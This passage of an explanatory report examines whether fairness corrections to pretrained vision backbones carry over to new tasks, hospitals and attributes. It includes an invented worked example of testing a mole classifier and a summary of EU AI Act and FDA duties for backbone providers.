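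Most teams can't train a new backbone, so a test on existing ones is more relevant to them. Shkabrii and colleagues ran such a test with FairSplit, which keeps features tied to gender away from the classifier. They froze three backbones and used gender labels to train a small network on top of each to predict "high cheekbones" in CelebA. They then fixed the selected features and trained a new linear head on them to predict "young", without gender labels.

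| Backbone | Average precision, ordinary (%) | Average precision, FairSplit (%) | Parity gap, ordinary | Parity gap, FairSplit | Equalized odds gap, ordinary | Equalized odds gap, FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 96.5 | 93.1 | 21.4 | 9.1 | 23.6 | 4.8 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 96.6 | 93.6 | 23.4 | 12.2 | 29.4 | 8.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 95.2 | 90.9 | 23.5 | 9.1 | 35.3 | 7.1 |

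The equalized odds gap here is the difference between the groups' true positive rates plus the difference between their false positive rates. The correction carried over well by both measures. With DINOv2, it reduced the parity gap by 61% on the new task and by 47% on the task it was made for. Shkabrii and colleagues chose the settings on one of the CLIP backbones and reused them on the other two, so separate tuning doesn't explain the result.

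However, the new task was an easy test of the correction because both labels describe the same collection of faces and gender was the sensitive attribute for both. The paper tested only this pair of labels, and the new head was linear. Non-linear networks can still recover gender from FairSplit's features, so a team that trained a larger, non-linear head for its new task might bring back some of the bias.

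### From faces to everyday photographs

Corrections for CLIP often learn from labelled photos of faces, but many products use other kinds of photos. Lian and colleagues compared several corrections on both. SFID and FairerCLIP, which learn from face datasets, reduced the largest gap in classifying hair colour on CelebA from 45.0 points to about 41.5.

Neither method helped on FACET's pictures of people at work and in other everyday scenes. The average gap between women and men in recognising occupations was 8.9 points for ordinary CLIP, 9.3 with SFID and 9.2 with FairerCLIP. Lian and colleagues think the methods failed because they rely on face pictures. That is probably only part of the explanation, because two other methods that use no labelled pictures and correct only the text features also failed to narrow the gap.

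The same two face-trained corrections did help with searches of Flickr30K, another collection of everyday photographs. The skew in the results, measured as MaxSkew multiplied by 100, fell from 20.3 to 13.6 with SFID and 12.2 with FairerCLIP. So the kind of task seems to matter as well as the kind of picture. The searches also became less accurate. Ordinary CLIP put the right picture among its first five results 91.0% of the time, compared with 86.8% for SFID and 87.9% for FairerCLIP.

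Some tests on outside datasets check only whether a correction has done damage. In *IndicFairFace*, Mohsin, Khan and colleagues (2026) collected faces from all 36 of India's states and territories. They found that a few states dominated the results when CLIP-type models searched for "Indian person". They used half of the faces to find and remove the feature directions that distinguish the states. On the other half, this reduced the variation between states in average similarity to the search phrase by about 37%.

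Accuracy on outside benchmarks such as ImageNet fell by less than 1.5% on average, which is good evidence that the correction is safe for other tasks. But a photo agency couldn't tell from this result whether the regional bias would also shrink in its own collection, where clothes, lighting and backgrounds differ.

### When training continues after the correction

The FairSplit test kept the corrected features fixed, so the new head could use only the information that remained after the correction. Full fine-tuning can let a model relearn what a correction removed.

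Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, studied this with three families of models that process pictures and text together. They trained each pretrained model for one more pass through captioned pictures, replacing gendered captions with neutral ones. For example, "A woman walking her dog" became "A person walking their dog". The share of neutral captions rose from 15% at the start to 100% at the end. As a control, they trained the original models for an extra pass with unchanged captions.

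Cabello and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for several tasks and compared performance on pictures whose captions or questions mentioned men, women or people of unspecified gender. For most models, the neutral captions narrowed the performance gaps between these groups in answering questions about pictures and matching pictures with text, without a significant loss of performance. The researchers do not claim the same benefit for visual reasoning, which they also tested.

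The same study also measured bias amplification, which is how much a model exaggerates the links between gender and objects in its training data. Amplification before fine-tuning was unrelated to amplification afterwards, so a developer who neutralises captions can't use the pretrained model's score to predict whether the fine-tuned model will be less biased.

Results from language models are less encouraging. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tested RoBERTa, fine-tuned to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. Before fine-tuning, the team used projection to remove gender directions from the model's word features, much as researchers do with image features. This reduced the bias in the pretrained model but hardly affected the finished classifier. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon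 whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she", however strong the correction was.

The biographies explained most of the remaining gaps. In a regression, a 10% rise in the share of an occupation's biographies that use "she" was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. A reduction in the pretrained model's bias as large as the one the correction achieved for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% change in that ratio.

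When Steed and colleagues rebalanced the biographies by dropping ones with the more common pronoun in each occupation, however, the gaps stayed almost the same. They point out that rebalancing changes how often women and men appear but not how the texts describe them. Wang and Russakovsky had more success with rebalancing in vision, so the language result may not apply directly to images. It is still a reason not to assume that a corrected backbone will stay corrected after fine-tuning on skewed data.

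### Moving to a new hospital

Medical imaging provides the largest test of whether corrections still work when the population changes. For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston. The networks covered four diagnostic tasks and four attributes: age, race, sex, and sex combined with race. Some were trained in the ordinary way, and others with corrections such as Group DRO or adversarial training, which discourages a network from encoding the patient's group.

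The team measured the gap between groups in the errors most likely to delay treatment. For disease labels, this error was how often a model missed the disease in patients who had it. For the label "no finding", it was how often a model called ill patients healthy.

The corrections worked well on other X-rays from Boston. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a 20-point gap in the rate of missed cases between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. The best corrected models closed this gap with similar overall accuracy. But for "no finding", models with smaller error gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration, so the reliability of their predicted probabilities varied more between groups.

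Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from Spain, Vietnam and other parts of the United States. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For detecting fluid around the lungs, the correlation between fairness across age groups in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98. For detecting a collapsed lung, the correlation for fairness across combined sex and race groups was −0.50, so the models that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

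| Correlation between fairness in Boston and elsewhere | Combinations of task and attribute |
|---|---|
| Negative | 5 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 or higher | 8 |

A negative correlation means that a hospital could not use the Boston results to choose the fairest model, but it does not prove that correcting a model made it less fair elsewhere.

The collections differ in ways that could easily keep a correction from carrying over. A collapsed lung appears in 3.4% of the Boston X-rays, 8.7% of those from Stanford and 0.3% of those from Alicante. More than a fifth of the Hanoi X-rays show patients under 18, an age group missing from the Boston data.

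Even a classifier that treats every image the same way can have equal miss rates across groups at one hospital and unequal rates at another. Suppose it detects every clear case of a disease and misses every faint one. If 20% of the ill patients in each age group have faint signs at the first hospital, its miss rate is 20% for both groups. If the figures at the next hospital are 10% for older patients and 30% for younger ones, its miss rates there differ by 20 percentage points.

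Yang and colleagues found that the models encoding the least information about patients' demographics were often the fairest at new hospitals. A developer with no data from the new hospital could use this finding to choose a model. However, in the RAD-DINO comparison described earlier, stronger encoding of demographics did not reliably predict unequal performance, so the pattern may not hold for every kind of model.

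### Changing the sensitive attribute

A correction for gender won't necessarily reduce bias by age, skin tone or income. Projecting out a gender direction leaves any information about age that is orthogonal to it. If age and gender are correlated in the images, the correction may also shrink or widen the age gap. The guarantee from Shen and colleagues likewise depends on α for one attribute, and α can be small for gender but large for race.

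The closest real example is SigLIP 2. After Google balanced gender in the training data, the model's tendency to default to men shrank, but its accuracy gap between income groups barely changed. This is only weak evidence that corrections don't carry over, because the two measures concern different kinds of bias.

Correcting bias one attribute at a time can still leave bias against people with a particular combination of attributes. A model might be equally accurate for women and men, and for people with lighter and darker skin, but less accurate for darker-skinned women. Lian and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. Their method can correct for combinations of attributes, but someone has to specify the combinations first.

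The table grades the evidence for each kind of change.

| What changes | Does the correction carry over? | Strength of evidence | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A related task | Usually, with some loss of accuracy | Moderate | Consistent results on three frozen backbones and ten face labels, but always for gender |
| An unrelated task | Sometimes | Weak | Corrections learned from faces helped with searches but not with occupations, and few studies test distant tasks |
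| The population | Unpredictably | Fairly strong | Thousands of models and several outside collections, but only for chest X-rays |
| The sensitive attribute | Probably not | Very weak | No direct test, only theory and an indirect comparison between SigLIP models |

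## What do practitioners check before deployment, and what does the law ask of them?

A correction that works for one group of patients may fail for another, so a team that builds on a downloaded backbone needs to test its own classifier before release. Nobody knows how many teams do, because researchers have mostly studied what developers write about their models, which is easy to collect, and rarely what teams check before release.

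### Evidence from interviews and model cards

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) comes closest to direct evidence of what practitioners check. Its researchers interviewed people who reuse models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, about how they choose a model, which attributes matter and what makes them trust it. Bias between groups was not one of the main themes. The researchers recruited from the site's most active contributors, who had published between 4 and 2,500 models each and may be more careful than a team that downloads just one.

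A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model, and a datasheet is the equivalent for a dataset. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reproduces the original model card template by Mitchell and colleagues, which covers the intended uses, the groups and conditions that could affect performance, and the training data. A developer who can't describe the training data fully should at least give its distribution over those groups and conditions. For a backbone, this could be the share of pictures from each world region.

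Most model cards leave much of this out. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets and 18% reported anything about bias. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 97,900 models, of which 39% listed a dataset, 17% listed technical limitations and 10% had a safety risk assessment. The two studies used different methods, so the higher figure for datasets does not prove that disclosure has improved. A listed dataset may also be only the one used in the last fine-tuning round. The newer study found no entries for intended use or ethical considerations, probably because of how its software parsed the cards.

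A smaller study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), had more favorable results. Of the 100 model cards it examined, about 60% mentioned bias and fairness, though rarely in depth, and over 90% described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. The studies' results may differ partly because they sampled models of different popularity. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a finding that the 1,000 most-downloaded models had better documentation than the 1,000 least-downloaded.

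These figures cover models of all kinds, and the leading vision backbones are probably better documented than average. Their documentation still has gaps. For example, the DINOv3 report has no fairness results for pictures of people, and the SigLIP 2 report has none for occupational stereotypes.

### One classifier from backbone to release

A hypothetical company makes software for family doctors that checks photographs of moles and flags those a specialist should examine. The company wants to build its classifier on a public backbone but worries that the classifier will work less well on darker skin. All the results below are invented.

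Before any testing, the company decides which errors matter and how large a gap it will accept. A false positive sends a healthy patient to a specialist, and a false negative misses a cancer. The company will release the classifier only if it can show that the false positive rates for lighter and darker skin differ by less than 5 percentage points. It sets a separate limit for missed cancers.

#### Choosing the backbone

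The company reads the documentation for two candidates, A and B, to learn which images each was trained on, how it performs for different groups and what the licence allows. Neither developer has tested its backbone on moles, so the company can use the documentation to rule out a backbone but not to confirm that one is suitable.

The company then trains the same simple head on each backbone's frozen features and tests both resulting classifiers on photographs from clinics like those that will use the software. It sets each classifier's threshold so that it misses 10% of cancers overall, which makes the false positive rates comparable.

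#### How many pictures the test needs

A small test can miss a large gap. If both groups have a true false positive rate of p, and the test has n pictures of harmless moles per group, chance alone will produce a gap larger than the following in only about 5% of tests:

margin = 1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p at 10% and 100 pictures per group, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.18 ÷ 100), or 8.3 points. The company cannot tell a smaller measured gap from chance. Even a true gap of 8.3 points would be significant in only about half of tests, because the measured gap would fall below the margin as often as above it. Replacing 1.96 with 2.80 gives the size of the true gap that the company would detect in 80% of tests.

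| Harmless moles per group | Margin (points) | True gap detected 80% of the time (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.3 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 5,000 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The false positive rate is calculated only from harmless moles. The miss rate has to be calculated separately from cancers, which are much harder to collect. With 50 cancers per group and a miss rate of 10%, the margin of error on the difference between groups is 11.8 points, so a classifier that missed 5% of cancers in lighter skin and 15% in darker skin could easily pass the test.

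The formula also assumes that the pictures are independent. Suppose the company's 1,000 pictures per group come from only 200 patients, with five pictures each. If errors on the same patient's pictures have a correlation of 0.5, a standard adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The effective sample size falls to about 333 pictures per group, and the margin rises from 2.6 points to 4.6.

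Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. Six groups make 15 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level would produce 0.75 false alarms on average even if there were no real gaps. It helps to choose the main comparisons in advance and treat gaps found in the others as tentative until they are checked on new images.

#### Fine-tuning, correcting and retesting

The company collects 1,000 pictures of harmless moles per group, one per patient, and keeps another 1,000 per group untouched for the end.

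| Version tested | False positives, lighter skin | False positives, darker skin | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone A, new head | 9% | 15% | 6 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Backbone B, new head | 11% | 13% | 2 (−0.8 to 4.8) |
| Backbone B, fine-tuned | 6% | 10% | 4 (1.6 to 6.4) |
| Backbone B, corrected | 6% | 7% | 1 (−1.2 to 3.2) |
| Corrected version, untouched pictures | 6% | 8% | 2 (−0.2 to 4.2) |

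Backbone A has the lower rate for lighter skin, but the company picks B because it performs better on darker skin and has a smaller gap between the two groups. Fine-tuning then improves results for both groups but widens the gap, which the company would have missed if it had tested only the frozen backbone.

The company reviews the errors and notices that many of the wrongly flagged moles on darker skin were photographed in dim light. Its training data has few such pictures of harmless moles, so it collects more and fine-tunes again. The gap shrinks to 1 point on the pictures that guided this work and is 2 points on pictures the company had not used. It should report the second figure, because it could have adjusted the classifier to suit the first set.

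The upper end of the final interval is 4.2 points, so the classifier meets the 5-point limit. With 100 pictures per group and the same error rates, the interval would have run from −5.1 to 9.1 points. The gap would still not be statistically significant, but the classifier would fail the company's rule because the true gap could be as large as 9 points. A rule that allows release whenever no significant gap appears makes a small test easier to pass than a large one, while requiring the whole interval to stay below a limit makes a small test harder to pass.

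The company also compares each group's missed cancers before and after the correction, in case making the false positive rates fairer worsened diagnosis.

#### Recording the limits and monitoring

The model card should give the number of patients and the error rate for each group, and list what the company did not test. Here that might include children, certain phone cameras, and moles on the palms or soles. A clinic that needs the model for any of these then knows to run its own test first.

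After release, specialists examine the flagged moles, so the company can learn which flags were wrong. Nobody routinely examines the others, so to find missed cancers the company has to have specialists check a random sample of unflagged moles, or follow up those patients later. It should repeat the group tests when it changes the backbone, the threshold or the camera, or when the software moves to clinics with different patients.

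### What EU law asks of the classifier's maker

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on providers, the companies or people who put an AI system on the market under their own name. The strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which include software that sorts job applications or scores exams, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Medical software can also be high-risk if product law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, and the mole classifier would probably qualify. Under Article 16, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, providers must ensure that their high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements.

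Article 10, as published on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. They must take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce any they find, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. The training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. The article sets no maximum gap between groups and specifies no fairness measure, so the 5-point limit in the example is the company's own choice.

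The article also leaves open whether "training data" includes the pictures someone else used to pretrain the backbone. On one reading it does, because those pictures determined most of the finished classifier's weights. But a provider can't examine billions of pictures it doesn't have, and a strict version of this reading would rule out most public backbones. On a narrower reading, the duty covers only the provider's own data. Testing the finished classifier by group is sensible under either reading, since it can reveal harm from both sources.

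The European Commission promises further guidelines on meeting the high-risk requirements in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), and these may settle the question. Technical standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

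#### When the rules apply

These delays are one reason EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, set the new dates.

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Permission to use sensitive data to detect bias | 27 July 2026 |
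| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and exam scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, Article 10 therefore does not bind any provider. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply will come under them only if their design later changes significantly. Replacing the backbone would plausibly count as such a change. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

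The amendments could also reduce the duties for products such as the mole classifier. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives at least equal protection, and it can then limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Those articles include the rules on data and suppliers.

#### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A company needs to know patients' race to compare error rates by race, but EU data protection law generally forbids using data on racial or ethnic origin. The law treats this as a special category of data, along with health and sexual orientation. Gender and age aren't special categories, so a company can record them under the ordinary rules.

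The 2026 amendments moved the exception for bias testing into a new Article 4a. It lets providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on these conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective
- the provider limits reuse of the data and protects it, for example by replacing names with codes
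- only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access
- no other party receives the data
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- the provider records why it needed the data.

Synthetic pictures will often be a poor substitute because they may not reliably show the intended group, as happened with age in the generated chest scans described earlier.

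The law also bars the company from sharing the data with any other party, so it may be unable to send labelled pictures to an outside auditor or the backbone's developer for the release check. Because the law requires the data to be deleted, the company may also have to collect new labels for each later round of monitoring.

The previous exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to organisations that use such systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, if the bias could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or cause illegal discrimination. A backbone developer can now rely on the exception to test for racial bias, but the article explicitly creates no duty to do so.

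### What the backbone's developer owes the classifier's maker

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model or component for it to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The European Union has also allowed authorities to fine those who breach this duty. The duty will apply from the same dates as the other high-risk rules.

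Many backbones, however, will be exempt from this duty. It does not apply to people who make tools or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A model that anyone can download is not automatically exempt, because a licence that restricts who may use the model, or for what purpose, would probably not count as free and open-source.

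A company that starts from a finished image classifier may have a stronger claim to help from the original provider than one that starts from a bare backbone. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

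#### Is an image-only backbone a general-purpose AI model?

Because of the exemption, it matters whether a vision backbone counts as a general-purpose AI model. The Act defines such a model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. DINOv3 could fit that definition, since its features work for classification, object detection and many other tasks.

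The Commission uses a narrower test. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. For the largest DINOv3 model, a rough estimate of the operations is

GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × share of peak speed used

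Training DINOv3 took 61,440 GPU-hours. If the chips have a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second and ran at 40% of it, the total is about 0.9 × 10²³ operations, just below the threshold. A slightly higher percentage would put it over. But DINOv3 doesn't meet the second condition, regardless of compute, because it outputs lists of numbers rather than language or pictures. A CLIP model used as a backbone doesn't meet it either, because it compares texts with images but generates neither.

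This probably settles the matter in practice, but not completely. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions, so an unusually general model can qualify even if it generates nothing. A recital of the Act also suggests that models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale. The largest DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained this way. The Commission's examples of models outside the definition include systems that sharpen images, play chess or predict the weather, but no image encoder. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

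If a backbone did qualify as a general-purpose model, its provider would have to publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It would also have to tell companies that build on the model what type of data was used, where the data came from and how the provider selected it. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from the second duty but not from the summary. A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model takes on these duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute.

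A backbone inside a chatbot is different because the complete model generates language. If that model counts as general-purpose, its provider must cover the training data in the summary.

### What the US medical device regulator asks

The US Food and Drug Administration addresses pretrained models more directly than the AI Act does. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, which is not binding, recommends that a company seeking permission to sell a device state whether it used a pretrained model and, if so, specify the pretraining dataset and how it obtained the model. The draft also recommends reporting the device's performance for relevant groups of patients.

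For the mole classifier, the company could name public Instagram posts as the source of DINOv3's training data, or Google's WebLI collection as the source of SigLIP 2's. Neither the company nor the regulator could use that information to count how many of the pictures show darker skin. Naming a dataset is therefore a much lower standard than opening it to inspection, and the results by patient group matter more to the device's safety.

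### Who is responsible when the training data is undisclosed?

Suppose the mole classifier turns out to miss more cancers in darker skin, and the backbone's developer never disclosed what data the backbone was trained on. Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, the company that put the classifier on the market would still be responsible for the classifier's compliance. If the backbone was open-source and did not count as a general-purpose model, its developer would have had no duty under Article 25(4) to tell the company anything.

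There are good reasons to hold the company responsible. It chose what the product would be used for and on which patients, and only it could test the finished product on similar patients. The company also profits from the sale, whereas the backbone's developer may be a university group that released its work for free.

But testing is a weak substitute for knowing the data, because the company can test only for biases that it suspects or discovers. With a description of the pretraining pictures, it could see where to look, for instance by learning that most pictures of diseased skin came from one type of camera. And if a thousand companies use the same backbone, each has to repeat checks that the backbone's developer could have done once.

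A fairer division of the work would give each side the part that only it can do. The developer would describe the data, including how it filtered the pictures and captions, and publish results by group. The company would test the finished classifier. The AI Act comes close to this for paid components, where the two sides must make an agreement, but for many free backbones it leaves nearly all the work to the company.

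Until that changes, a company can test more widely when information is missing, and record its questions to the developer and the answers it got. If two backbones do equally well in its own tests, it should prefer the one with open training data, because it can search that data for the cause if an unexpected bias appears after release.
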